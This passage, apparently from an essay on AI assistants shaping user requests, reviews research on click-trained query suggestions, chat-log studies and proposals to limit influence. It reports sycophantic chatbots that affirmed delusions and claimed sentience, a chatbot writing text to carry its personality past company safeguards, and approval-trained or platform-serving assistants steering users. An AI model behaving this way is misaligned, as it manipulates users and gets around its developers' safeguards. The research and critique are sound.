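In the first stage, the model learns by imitation. Language models analyse four weeks of real conversations and list what each user might want to know next. They draft follow-up queries for each possibility, then human annotators and another model select and correct them. This produces 15,000 examples. In the second stage, the model practises on 12,000 more conversations. It writes several sets of follow-ups for each one, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. Each suggested query *q* earns

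*r*(*q*) = 0.6 × *R*(*q*) + 0.4 × *p*(*q*).

*R*(*q*) is 1 if a large language model judges that the query meets every item on a quality checklist written by experts, and 0 otherwise. *p*(*q*) is the probability that the user will click on the query, as predicted by a small model trained on past clicks.

Once a model has learned to meet the checklist, predicted clicks determine most of what it still learns from this reward. The checklist counts for more in the raw reward, where a query that passes and has a 10% chance of a click earns 0.64, while one that fails and has a 30% chance earns only 0.12. But the training method subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose every query in a batch passes, half with a 5% chance of a click and half with a 15% chance. Their rewards are 0.62 and 0.66, with an average of 0.64 and a standard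 deviation of 0.02, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. In Alibaba's tests, 88% of the fully trained model's suggestions passed a similar checklist.

A separate reward of equal weight encourages variety. For each thing the user might want, it estimates the chance that at least one suggestion matches. If two suggestions match with chances of 0.6 and 0.7, the estimate is

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.7) = 0.88.

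This makes it less likely that all the buttons show the same query in different words. It also gives some influence to whoever lists what users might want. Here language models wrote the list and annotators checked it, so covering a need they all overlooked earns no reward.

In a week-long test on real users, the click-through rate was 48.24% higher than for a version that relied on written instructions without extra training, and 16.7% higher than for the trained model Alibaba was already using. The company did not disclose the actual rates. A 48% gain could mean a rise from 2% to about 3%, or from 10% to nearly 15%, and the assistant would have written far more of the requests in the second case.

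Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, had earlier trained a similar system with more emphasis on clicks. Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, set out to maximise the chance that the user clicks on at least one suggestion. If a model predicts clicks on three suggestions with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

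With 5%, 4% and 3%, it comes to about 11.5%. Baidu's system generates many possible sets, and training moves it towards those with many predicted clicks and away from those with few.

The company tried this in three places: follow-up questions after an answer, short instructions for creative writing such as "more elegant", and a hint in the search box. Over seven days, clicks rose by an average of 63%, 24% and 42% respectively, compared with the model before this training. The predicted increases were about twice as large (120%, 56% and 78%). The click predictor also tended to score longer queries higher, and selecting for high scores often produced several suggestions that meant nearly the same thing, so the engineers had to correct for both. Some of the predicted improvement therefore came from the predictor's mistakes.

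Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quality Over Clicks* that suggested queries may attract clicks even when they are misleading or the assistant can't answer them, so the researchers reward quality rather than clicks.

### Suggestions before the user has asked for anything

The phone maker OPPO's assistant, Xiaobu, which has over 150 million monthly users, suggests queries as soon as someone opens it. Unlike follow-up questions, these suggestions don't start from something the user said. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that writes them. The model receives the person's location, some facts from their profile and the queries they have clicked on before, but not their reason for opening the assistant this time. It writes five queries in under a fifth of a second, and other software chooses up to three to display.

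During training, a set of queries counts as good if the user clicks on any of those displayed, and as bad otherwise. The engineers give less weight to groups of users who click a lot, so they don't dominate the data, and more weight to sets that the query-ranking software scored highly. They retrain the model daily on recent records.

InitGen replaced a model that already wrote suggestions and had also learned from clicks. In the comparison, the click-through rate rose from 0.95% to 1.61%, displayed suggestions from 3.8 million to 4.5 million, and clicks from 36,263 to 72,328. At the old rate, the additional displays would have brought only about 6,500 of the 36,065 extra clicks, so the rest came from the higher rate.

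InitGen's past suggestions also influence its future ones. Suppose a man taps "What's my horoscope for tomorrow?" because it is there. That tap goes into his history, so InitGen may suggest more horoscopes, and a few more taps will look like a settled interest. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that repeated training on data a model has influenced can amplify existing biases. Partly for that reason, they discard older records, but the recent clicks are also responses to suggestions the system wrote.

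Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, suggests searches on its home page before shoppers type anything. Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, describe the feature as a means of "intent capture and demand discovery". Their model generates a list of searches from a shopper's age, gender, city, and recent searches and clicks. Its reward depends on the suggestions' predicted clicks, their length, and how closely they resemble searches that shoppers clicked on or that the existing system ranked highly. The engineers update the click predictions and the model daily.

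Taobao tested the new suggestions against its existing ones for 30 days. The click-through rate per user rose by 7.42%, orders that the company attributes to the suggestions by 10.31%, and seven-day retention by 3.73%. But the number of people who searched at all rose by only 0.20%, so most of the effect must have been on people who would have searched anyway.

Orders are better evidence than clicks, since a purchase costs money, but an attributed order isn't necessarily an additional one. If a shopper who was going to type "rain boots" taps that suggestion instead and buys the same pair, the company can credit the suggestion with the sale. Xu and colleagues don't report total spending, returned goods or whether buyers were satisfied. People who come back within a week may have found the site useful or just got into the habit of browsing it. The month-long trial of warm chatbots showed that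 people can want more of something without being better off.

### Needs anticipated or demand created

Alibaba, Baidu and OPPO all got more clicks by training their models on clicks. One explanation is that the models learned to anticipate what people need, so a commuter who opens an assistant at seven every morning to check the trains can now do it with one tap. The other is that the models learned which suggestions people will accept, and so produced requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

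Some evidence suggests that these systems anticipate what users would ask. Baidu gave its model examples of what people had typed themselves after similar searches, and predicted clicks fell noticeably when the examples were removed. Suggestions that resemble people's own next questions therefore seem to attract more clicks. At OPPO, adding the user's location and profile raised the click-through rate by 11.6%, as we would expect if the suggestions reflected users' real circumstances. At Alibaba, human judges assessed suggestions on relevance, wording and how much new information a question would bring. They preferred the trained model's suggestions to those of a model given only instructions, and they liked the suggestions less when engineers removed predicted clicks from the reward, so clicks evidently carried some information about quality.

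Some of the demand may also be new. Taobao wants its suggestions to include things shoppers weren't looking for, and 79% of the new model's searches were ones that no other part of the suggestion system produced. Shoppers might still have typed those searches themselves, but a system designed to surprise them probably does more than anticipate what they would have typed. Tapping a suggestion also takes so little effort that shoppers may do it when they only slightly want the item, as with accepting the offer of a desk redesign.

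The two explanations can both be true, even of the same person. Someone may have wanted to cook more for years but never asked for a recipe until a button suggested it. That request is induced, but it serves an old need. Someone else may tap the same button out of idle curiosity. To judge the proxy claim, we would need to know how common each case is, and we can't tell them apart by clicks alone.

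The companies compared new suggestions with older ones or with another model's, so none of the tests measured what the same users would have asked without suggestions. Suppose 10,000 people open an assistant, and a new model raises the number who tap a suggestion from 300 to 500. The company's test would give the same result whether 450 of those 500 people would have typed the same request anyway or only 50 would have. In the first case the model has mostly saved them typing, while in the second it has induced 450 requests.

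Withholding suggestions from a randomly chosen group would help show how many requests the suggestions change. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 people without suggestions begin by asking for a recipe, compared with 350 of 10,000 who see them. Apart from chance, the suggestions would have changed the first request of at least 150 people. The true number could be much higher, because any people steered away from recipes would offset some of those steered towards them. The comparison wouldn't identify which people had changed their request, or whether they were glad they did.

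In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm had little effect on people who were used to it, perhaps because they still followed the accounts it had led them to. Regular users of an assistant may likewise keep typing requests they first learned from its suggestion buttons. Hiding the buttons from them could make little difference, and the company might wrongly conclude that its suggestions had never influenced anyone. New users who have never seen a suggestion would make a better comparison group, although they may differ from regular users in other ways.

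The low click-through rate at OPPO, 1.61%, limits how much demand the suggestions could have created directly, even if every click were an induced request. With three suggestions on the screen, fewer than 5% of openings would lead to a click. Someone who opened the assistant once a day would tap about 18 suggestions a year, about 7 more than with the previous model.

But people can take an idea from a suggestion without tapping it. People who wrote with an AI that suggested sentences also took up its topics in words they typed themselves. People may also open Xiaobu and ask nothing, which would make taps a larger share of requests than of openings. OPPO reports clicks as a share of suggestions displayed, and the share of all requests that began as suggestions could be considerably higher.

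## Evidence from conversation logs

A company that only counts taps on its suggestions misses people who read a suggestion and later type the idea themselves. Conversation logs can help because they often record both what the system displayed and what people typed. They cover ordinary use, sometimes over many months. But nobody randomly assigned these people to different assistant behaviours, so we have to infer what caused a request from the order of events.

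### Search terms that were already on the screen

Researchers faced this problem with search engines before chatbots were common. In *Where Do All These Search Terms Come From?*, Hienert and Lusky (2017) analysed nine years of logs from Sowiport, a German digital library for the social sciences. They checked whether the library had already displayed each search term earlier in the session, before the user typed it. It had displayed 215,376 of the 562,426 terms, or 38%.

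Only 2.9% of all terms came from the feature that suggests search terms. The rest of the 38% had appeared in result lists or on pages about particular documents, so a record of accepted suggestions would have left out more than nine-tenths of the possible influence.

People may not have looked at a word that was on their screen. Hienert and Lusky also tracked the eyes of 32 social scientists and found that the participants had looked at about 78% of their search terms before typing them. But the task was to find documents similar to one on education inequality, so participants would naturally borrow that document's words.

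Someone may search for a word she has just read in the results and still have thought of it herself. If she searches for "school choice", the results will probably mention segregation, whether or not she already meant to search for that next. A good search engine displays words related to what people want, so many of their next search terms would appear on the screen even if nobody picked up an idea from it. We would need to know how large this overlap is without any influence. A rough estimate would be the overlap between people's next search terms and the second page of results, for people who never opened that page.

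### How people ask and what they ask for

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 chatbot users across 139,535 conversations. The users had these conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share them. The study used only the first message of each conversation. The assistant hasn't yet replied when the user writes that message, so any influence it had on the message must have carried over from earlier conversations.

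The study separates what people ask for from how they ask. In "Please write a Python program that sorts my photos", the program is the request and "please" is part of the phrasing. Among people who used the site over at least 15 days and for at least 10 conversations, the two developed very differently. After *i* conversations, the average number of different kinds was roughly

requests: 0.645*i* + 0.898

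phrasings: 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450.

That gives about four kinds of request and two phrasings after 5 conversations, and about fourteen kinds of request and three or four phrasings after 20. People settled into a way of asking almost at once, but they kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate. Consecutive requests became more alike over time, perhaps because people returned to the same project. Still, the continued arrival of new tasks counts against the idea that using a chatbot quickly narrows what people want from it.

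People tended to keep using the phrasings they started with. Zhu and colleagues chose 13 words and phrases, such as "please", "can you" and "help", and compared people who had used each one in their first five conversations with people who hadn't. Depending on the phrase, early users went on to use it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as the others. "Please" appeared in 29% of later conversations for people who had used it early and in 2.5% for the others. As a check, the researchers did the same with the letter "b", for which the ratio was only 2.2.

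Zhu and colleagues interpret this as path dependence, in which small early choices have lasting effects. A more mundane explanation is that some people say "please" to everyone. They tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each user an underlying tendency to use a word, and early use still strongly predicted later use. But a lifelong habit of politeness could produce the same result, because it would show up in both periods. The logs contain nothing from before the first conversation, and the researchers say their data can't support causal claims.

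The assistant may have had little to do with this. If it were drawing everyone towards one way of asking, we might expect different users' phrasings to grow more alike, but they did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that chatbots influence users less directly, by giving a passable answer to almost any wording, so that people have little reason to try another. Someone who gets a mediocre summary may conclude that this is the best the AI can do and never ask for a better one.

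People seemed to break these habits when they tried a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when the site added it. Each person's last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were nearly identical, but their first few with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's phrasings differ from each other. The researchers interpret this as renewed exploration. However, these people chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task.

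### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

We have to look inside conversations for evidence that an assistant's replies may be affecting people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the full account of the Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They used Claude models to classify conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether each could distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions.

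They mostly measured the potential for distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. They called a distortion actualised only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as regret. They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Kind of distortion | Example of the potential for it | Actualised cases in the December sample | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it was actualised |
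|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user lets the assistant decide who is in the right | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Action | The user sends messages the assistant wrote | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

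The cases of action distortion show how one fulfilled request can lead to the next. Some users asked the assistant for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came back for the next one, in conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The other person then replies to words the user didn't write, which makes it harder for the user to carry on alone. Some users later regretted what they had sent, saying things such as "it wasn't me", even though the assistant had done exactly what they asked.

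Sharma and colleagues found no actualised distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. They could detect it only if people recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might be content with the new ones. These logs are therefore least likely to reveal preference shifts, which are also the hardest kind of influence for request-based helpfulness to deal with.

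### What approval ratings reward

Given these approval figures, developers who reward an assistant for a thumbs-up will on average reward it more for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs or judgement than for other conversations. Ratings fell when people regretted a message, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

Users must also report their regret for it to appear in the company's records. Suppose an assistant writes a difficult message for 100 people and 80 of them approve. Thirty of those 80 later regret sending it, but only 5 return and change their rating, so the company's records show 75 approvals. Another assistant helps the same people find their own words, which takes longer, and gets 70 approvals and no regrets. Training on these ratings would favour the first assistant.

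Developers often train assistants on people's preferences indirectly. They train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these models on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over someone's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the top-scoring reply took over, so the preference model neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it. It had also been trained to favour honest and harmless replies, which may have offset people's liking for replies that take over their judgement.

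We can't infer from the ratings how the same people would have rated a different reply. Someone in distress may approve of a conversation because it was kind, despite a dubious claim in the middle. The finding was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously. But a thumbs-up applies to the whole conversation, and most people never give one. The models trained on simulated feedback are stronger evidence that training can teach a model to exploit approval, because researchers controlled what the simulated users rewarded.

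### The assistant's question and the user's next message

Assistants also ask questions, and researchers can use logs to compare what people write next. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied four public collections of conversations, including one in which humans wrote the assistant's side. They distinguished questions that invite thought, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from practical ones, such as "Would you like me to continue?" Questions that invite thought made up only 17 to 28% of the assistants' questions.

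They paired each thought-provoking question with a practical one from a similar model, on a similar topic and after similar messages from the user. In the three collections with real AI replies, people's next messages were about 3 to 11 words longer after the thought-provoking question. Another language model judged those messages to express curiosity more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points. But people asked a question of their own more often in only one collection, by 2 points, and less often in the other two.

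The extra length isn't surprising, since "yes" is a complete answer to "Would you like me to continue?" The judgement of curiosity is more informative, because the judge had to separate curiosity from just answering the assistant, but the result was fragile. When Borah and colleagues followed conversations over five later messages, people showed less curiosity after the thought-provoking questions for the first three messages, about the same at the fourth, and 1.4 points more at the fifth. They call the late rise encouraging, but it is small, and they had only 1,861 messages for the whole comparison.

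They also asked 50 people to compare possible replies. People most often preferred a direct answer, but when asked which reply would keep them thinking about the topic, they chose the thought-provoking question more often. An assistant that learned from their preferences would ask fewer such questions, but it might ask more if it learned from how long people stayed in the conversation.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

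*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers much more extreme cases, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

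One person asked a chatbot to write a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the person pasted it into new conversations, revising it along the way, so the chatbot's past output became the person's next request.

When either side expressed romantic interest or affection, the conversation tended to go on for much longer. Moore and colleagues say such messages could be either a cause or a result of people talking for longer. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots is better evidence about the direction of causation, because the researchers set the warmth themselves. Attachment grew faster with the warm versions.

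These logs show that such exchanges happen and what they look like, but not how common they are. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether 80% is an unusual rate of sycophancy.

### Features that nobody asked for

Programmers who work with coding agents describe the same process more positively. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied blog posts by four experienced programmers. One of them, Peter Steinberger, often gave the agent a vague request, watched what it built and then asked for changes. OpenAI's agent Codex built features that he "didn't even think of", and instead of starting again, he asked for improvements to these features he had never requested.

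*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a similar experience with a grading system whose developer was also its user and the expert on grading. Some requirements, such as legal compliance, were clear in advance. Others were "discoverable", meaning the developer could settle them only with a running version. The difference first became apparent on the third day, because of a feature that matched its specification exactly.

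Software developers discovered needs this way long before they had AI. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) points out that they often recognised a need only while writing the code, for instance when a slow response made them realise that the program had to do several things at once. A coding agent makes trial versions easier to build, so people may discover more needs this way without the agent steering them. But a working feature can also make people want it, and logs can't distinguish the two cases any better than clicks on suggested queries can.

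In a survey by Ververs and colleagues in August and September 2026, 83% of 171 coding-agent users said that the human should mainly or entirely decide what a task must achieve to be acceptable. Only 54% said the same about developing and criticising ideas for a plan. The rest wanted the agent to do at least half of that work. The sample isn't representative, but the answers illustrate how someone can approve every feature and still get many of the ideas from the agent.

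### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Users' prior interest can make an assistant appear to influence their requests even when it has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant for a desk lamp, and half of them are already thinking about redoing their office. Of these, 40% will ask for a redesign whether or not the assistant offers one, as will 5% of the other 500. The assistant picks up hints in what people write, so it makes the offer to 400 of the first group and 100 of the second.

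| | People | Redesign requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the offer | 500 | 160 + 5 = 165 | 33% |
| Got no offer | 500 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 12% |

The offer has no effect on anyone here, yet people who got it are almost three times as likely to ask. If the logs recorded who was already interested, we could compare equally interested people and the difference would disappear, but people don't type everything they have in mind. Borah and colleagues matched conversations to approximate this comparison, but they acknowledge that prior interest or task complexity could still explain their results.

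The task can also change how people write. Zhu and colleagues found that people phrased requests for emotional support very differently from their other requests. If someone starts using an assistant for support after a divorce, both the subject and the style of their messages will change, and the assistant may not have caused either change.

Changes in who uses a system, or who rates it, can look like changes in how people behave. Among the rated Claude conversations, those with the potential for distortion became more common during 2025 and rose sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models came out around then, but people may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have bothered to rate ordinary mistakes, so personal conversations made up more of the rated sample.

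Following the same people over time would help with this last problem, provided the company also records who leaves. Researchers could measure prior interest by asking a sample of users to write down what they want before they open the assistant. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across several conversations, and randomised trials. The company tests of suggested queries already assign people at random, but they compare one set of suggestions with another rather than with no suggestions.

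Existing logs may also contain some useful randomness. Chat models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same conversation might end with an offer on one run and without it on another. A company could rerun stored conversations many times with the same model to estimate how likely each offer was. It could then compare people who got an offer with people who had the same chance of getting it but didn't. This would control for prior interest, even if users never mentioned it, because the model can respond only to what is in the conversation.

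The company could not learn from any of this whether people were glad of what they asked for. To find out, it could contact a random sample of users a month later and ask whether they had sent the message and whether they would send it again. The sample would include people who regretted it and never came back to complain.

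## Ways to limit or justify influence on requests

A company might survey its users a month after their requests and find that many regretted the ones its assistant had led them to make. The simplest response would be to stop the assistant from making suggestions that users didn't ask for. If a user asked for a desk lamp, the assistant would find one and suggest nothing else. The company could adopt this rule without judging what is good for its users.

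We know little about what users would lose under the rule, because no company test of suggested queries compared showing suggestions with showing none. The rule also leaves most of the assistant's influence in place. Someone who types "ideas for my study?" has asked for suggestions, and the assistant must still decide which ideas to list and how to order and word them.

### Capping the drift

An alternative is to let the assistant influence people, but only up to a limit. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call this bounded influence. They write θ*ₜ* for a person's preferences at time *t*, and compare the assistant's actual behaviour with a baseline:

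Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θ*ₜ* | actual behaviour], E[θ*ₜ* | baseline] ).

Here E is an average over possible outcomes, and *d* is a measure of distance. The assistant must keep Δ(*t*) below a cap at every moment and its sum over the whole period within a budget, *B*.

We can try this on the 25 people who asked for a redesign only because the assistant offered one. The earlier invented figures give two values for what a redesign is worth to each of them, one based on their tastes without the offer and one based on their tastes with it. If we use that worth as θ, the divergence is the difference between the two values.

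| Group | People | Average worth without the offer | Average worth with the offer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in bad light for years | 10 | £260 | £300 | £40 |
| Acquired a taste for interiors | 10 | £80 | £240 | £160 |
| Underestimated the cost | 5 | £50 | £150 | £100 |
| All 25 together | 25 | £146 | £246 | £100 |

A cap of £60 per person would allow the offer only to the people who had worked in bad light. This is a good result because only they gain by their earlier tastes, but the assistant would have to know who they were. If it treated all 100 lamp buyers as one average customer, and the offer didn't change the other 75 people's tastes, the divergence would be only £25 and everyone would get the offer.

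The good result is also partly luck, because the cap limits how far tastes move whether or not the person gains. If an offer raised the value someone placed on a £200 redesign from £260 to £400, she would gain by both standards, yet the cap would forbid the offer. The formula can also miss large changes, because it compares averages. If an assistant's remarks about decor are equally likely to make a man value a redesign £100 more or £100 less, the average doesn't move and the divergence is zero.

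A lasting change counts against the budget every time divergence is measured. Suppose we measure it monthly and the budget is £1,000. Each person who acquired a taste for interiors uses up £160 every month, so the assistant exceeds the limit in the seventh month even if it never mentions interiors again. Over a long enough period, any lasting change of taste exceeds any budget, including a taste for Jane Austen. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so an assistant could shift someone's tastes by the full permitted amount overnight.

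Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For desk lamps, we might choose a conscientious salesperson in a furniture shop. If 20 of 100 customers would ask for a redesign after talking to the salesperson, the assistant's offer adds 10 requests, compared with 25 when the baseline is silence. Choosing the salesperson as the baseline means deciding that the salesperson's level of influence is normal.

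Kanwal and Tran have not tested the idea. Their cap limits a system that maximises an estimate of the person's true wellbeing, so their scheme depends on a judgement about welfare. A developer could apply the same cap to an assistant that only fulfils requests, and would then need to estimate what people want but not what is good for them.

They also propose that an AI's influence should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. This proposal is easier to defend because it would forbid the false claim about the laptop warranty but let the assistant mention that glare causes headaches, however much that changed what someone asked for.

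### Random order and lists

A developer could keep the suggestions but randomise their order, so that no option always has the advantage of coming first. That advantage can be large, as it was for posts near the top of the imitation Reddit page.

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) analyses how an assistant can steer people through the order of its questions. In its mathematical model, the user doesn't yet know what she thinks of the options. The assistant divides the options into groups, she picks the group that appeals to her most on average, and this repeats until one option is left. The assistant knows what the platform earns from each option but not how much the user would like it.

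Suppose three restaurants are worth 5, 9 and 0 to a user, and the platform earns most from the one worth 5. The assistant names that restaurant and asks, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other two are worth 4.5 on average, so she accepts, and never finds out that one of them was worth 9. If the assistant had named the restaurant worth 9 first, she would have taken it.

If the assistant named the restaurants in random order, she would get the one worth 5 a third of the time and the one worth 9 otherwise, or about 7.7 on average. That is better than 5, but a plain list of all three would have given her 9 every time. Random order may be more useful when there are too many options to list. It requires no judgement about welfare, but someone still has to decide which options can appear, and the order still pushes each user towards whichever comes first.

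Banchio and colleagues, however, study randomising as a way to benefit the platform, not to protect users. A platform that always recommends items in the same order risks earning almost nothing, because it may meet a user who dislikes whatever it recommends first. Suppose it earns 10 from either of two restaurants and 1 from the third. If it starts with each of the two profitable ones half the time, it earns on average at least 55% of what it could have earned from any user had it known her tastes. With *n* items, the best random policy always guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount. Writing for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, but in the model it is the platform that suffers. An assistant that varies its suggestions may therefore still be steering people.

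The model more strongly supports letting users leave easily. If a user might leave, and the platform doesn't know how good her alternative is, the platform's best policy is to give every item some chance of appearing and to use lists more. If she never leaves and knows nothing about the hidden items, its best policy is to show her only the most profitable item. This supports Hayek's argument that competition limits a producer's influence, provided that people know there is something else to choose.

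Companies could also tell people about the steering. Salvi and colleagues predicted that this would help in their bookshop, but their warning and labels made no clear difference.

### Prompts that make people reflect

An assistant can prompt people to think about what they have missed instead of suggesting what to ask for. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tried this with 40 students in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*. The students had up to 25 minutes to research AI's effects on education using the AI search tool Perplexity. Half of them received metacognitive prompts, which ask people to think about their own thinking, such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" They had been told that the system generated the prompts, but a researcher watching over Zoom sent them by hand.

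Students who got the prompts asked about an average of 4.90 topics, compared with 2.60 for those who didn't. With the prompts, 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50% without them. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 with them. After a prompt, one student realised they had been reading only about benefits, because that was what Perplexity had produced. The student then asked about the drawbacks, so in that case the prompt corrected the search tool's earlier influence.

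In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the prompts and tested them on 146 people. Each person researched either whether students should be allowed to listen to music during exams or whether under-16s should be banned from social media. The researchers measured how widely each person's queries varied in meaning. On music, the average was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without. On social media, it was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that prompts broaden a search more when people know less about the subject and have weaker opinions.

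People who got the automated prompts were also more confident in their conclusions, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether that confidence was justified. That matters because answering questions about a smart lock made people feel less need to check the assistant's answer, even when the answer was faulty.

A reflective prompt is an unrequested suggestion, so the additional topics the students asked about were largely induced requests. This influence seems easier to defend than offering a redesign, because the person still supplies the idea. But using such prompts assumes that a broader search is better. Some students said the prompts interrupted them while they were following a thought, and someone who wants to know when the last train leaves doesn't need to consider other perspectives. If the assistant has to decide when to interrupt, it must judge whether this person would benefit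 from thinking longer, so it gives up neutrality of decision.

### Changing what developers reward

Developers can also stop rewarding assistants for clicks and approval. Simulations with context swapping and with penalties for shifting users' tastes suggest that changes to training can help. The experiment that reduced the distortion of writers' opinions suggests the same. But an assistant can influence people without being rewarded for it.

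The developer also needs something to reward instead. Using users' hindsight ratings still means accepting any taste the assistant has produced in them. A quality checklist reflects its writers' view of a good suggestion.

OpenAI's stated alternative is user benefit. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this commitment covers what the company intends when it trains its models, and so goes beyond directly measurable behaviour. A user can check whether ChatGPT wrote a tobacco company's business plan, but can't tell from the conversation what OpenAI rewarded in training. The company also promises never to use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. That should rule out secretly telling ChatGPT to promote certain books. It doesn't cover a shopping assistant that a retailer builds on the same model, or a preference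 for famous brands that nobody intended.

OpenAI's rules allow unrequested suggestions, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing. Both companies therefore expect an assistant to use some judgement about what is beneficial when deciding what to say, but leave the final decision to the user. This right to decide protects users from an assistant that acts without permission, but gives them less protection from an offer that changes what they want before they decide.

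### Comparing influence with fair deliberation

If some influence is unavoidable, we could judge it by comparing it with a process that most people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions on some policies, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then give their opinions again. If talking to an AI changes people's opinions in the same direction as the poll, that is some reassurance about the AI, and nobody has to agree on which opinion is correct.

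The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models, three-quarters of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. Across 65 policy proposals, average opinion changes after the policy conversations tended to resemble those in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so the resemblance came from discussing the policies and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects, although people rated some much more enjoyable and compelling than others.

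In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the AI conversations it was about the same as before. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people more than political opponents do, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Their experiment concerned opinions about policy, but the same test could be applied to requests. Suppose 100 lamp buyers spend an afternoon reading balanced information about home offices and talking to people who loved their redesigns and people who regretted them. If 12 of the 100 then want a redesign, the assistant's offer, which led 30 to ask for one, pushed people in the same direction as deliberation but much further. An offer that led only 12 people to ask wouldn't necessarily pass the test, because they might not be the same 12 who would want a redesign after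 deliberating. Nobody will run this test for every product, but it might be worth the expense for pensions or elective surgery.

This standard preserves a good deal of neutrality of aim because it applies to how people change their minds, not to what they come to think. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from Western liberal democracy and that someone has to select the briefing materials. The assistant can also keep its neutrality of decision, since the developer makes the comparison afterwards and the assistant doesn't have to assess each user's welfare.

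However, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments, or depart from the polls because it drew on a relevant fact the participants had not heard. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models rewarded for leaving people's views unchanged might keep people from changing their minds even when they want to. A tight cap on drift carries the same risk.

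### Widening what people can achieve

Sugden's opportunity criterion judged an arrangement by the options it gave people, but it was little help in choosing which options to mention. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, develop a related idea into an objective that an AI could pursue. They measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve if she tried, whatever she actually wants. With the settings they used in their experiment, her power in bits is

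*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²,

where *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it. If she can achieve either of two goals with certainty, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can pursue any of four goals but has only a 50% chance of achieving each, it is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. Squaring the probabilities means that a few dependable options can be worth more than many unreliable ones.

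Heitzig and Potham also work out how many options the AI should offer. A longer menu covers more goals, but people are more likely to pick something they didn't mean to. When each option serves a different goal, the best number is about

*e*^β − 1,

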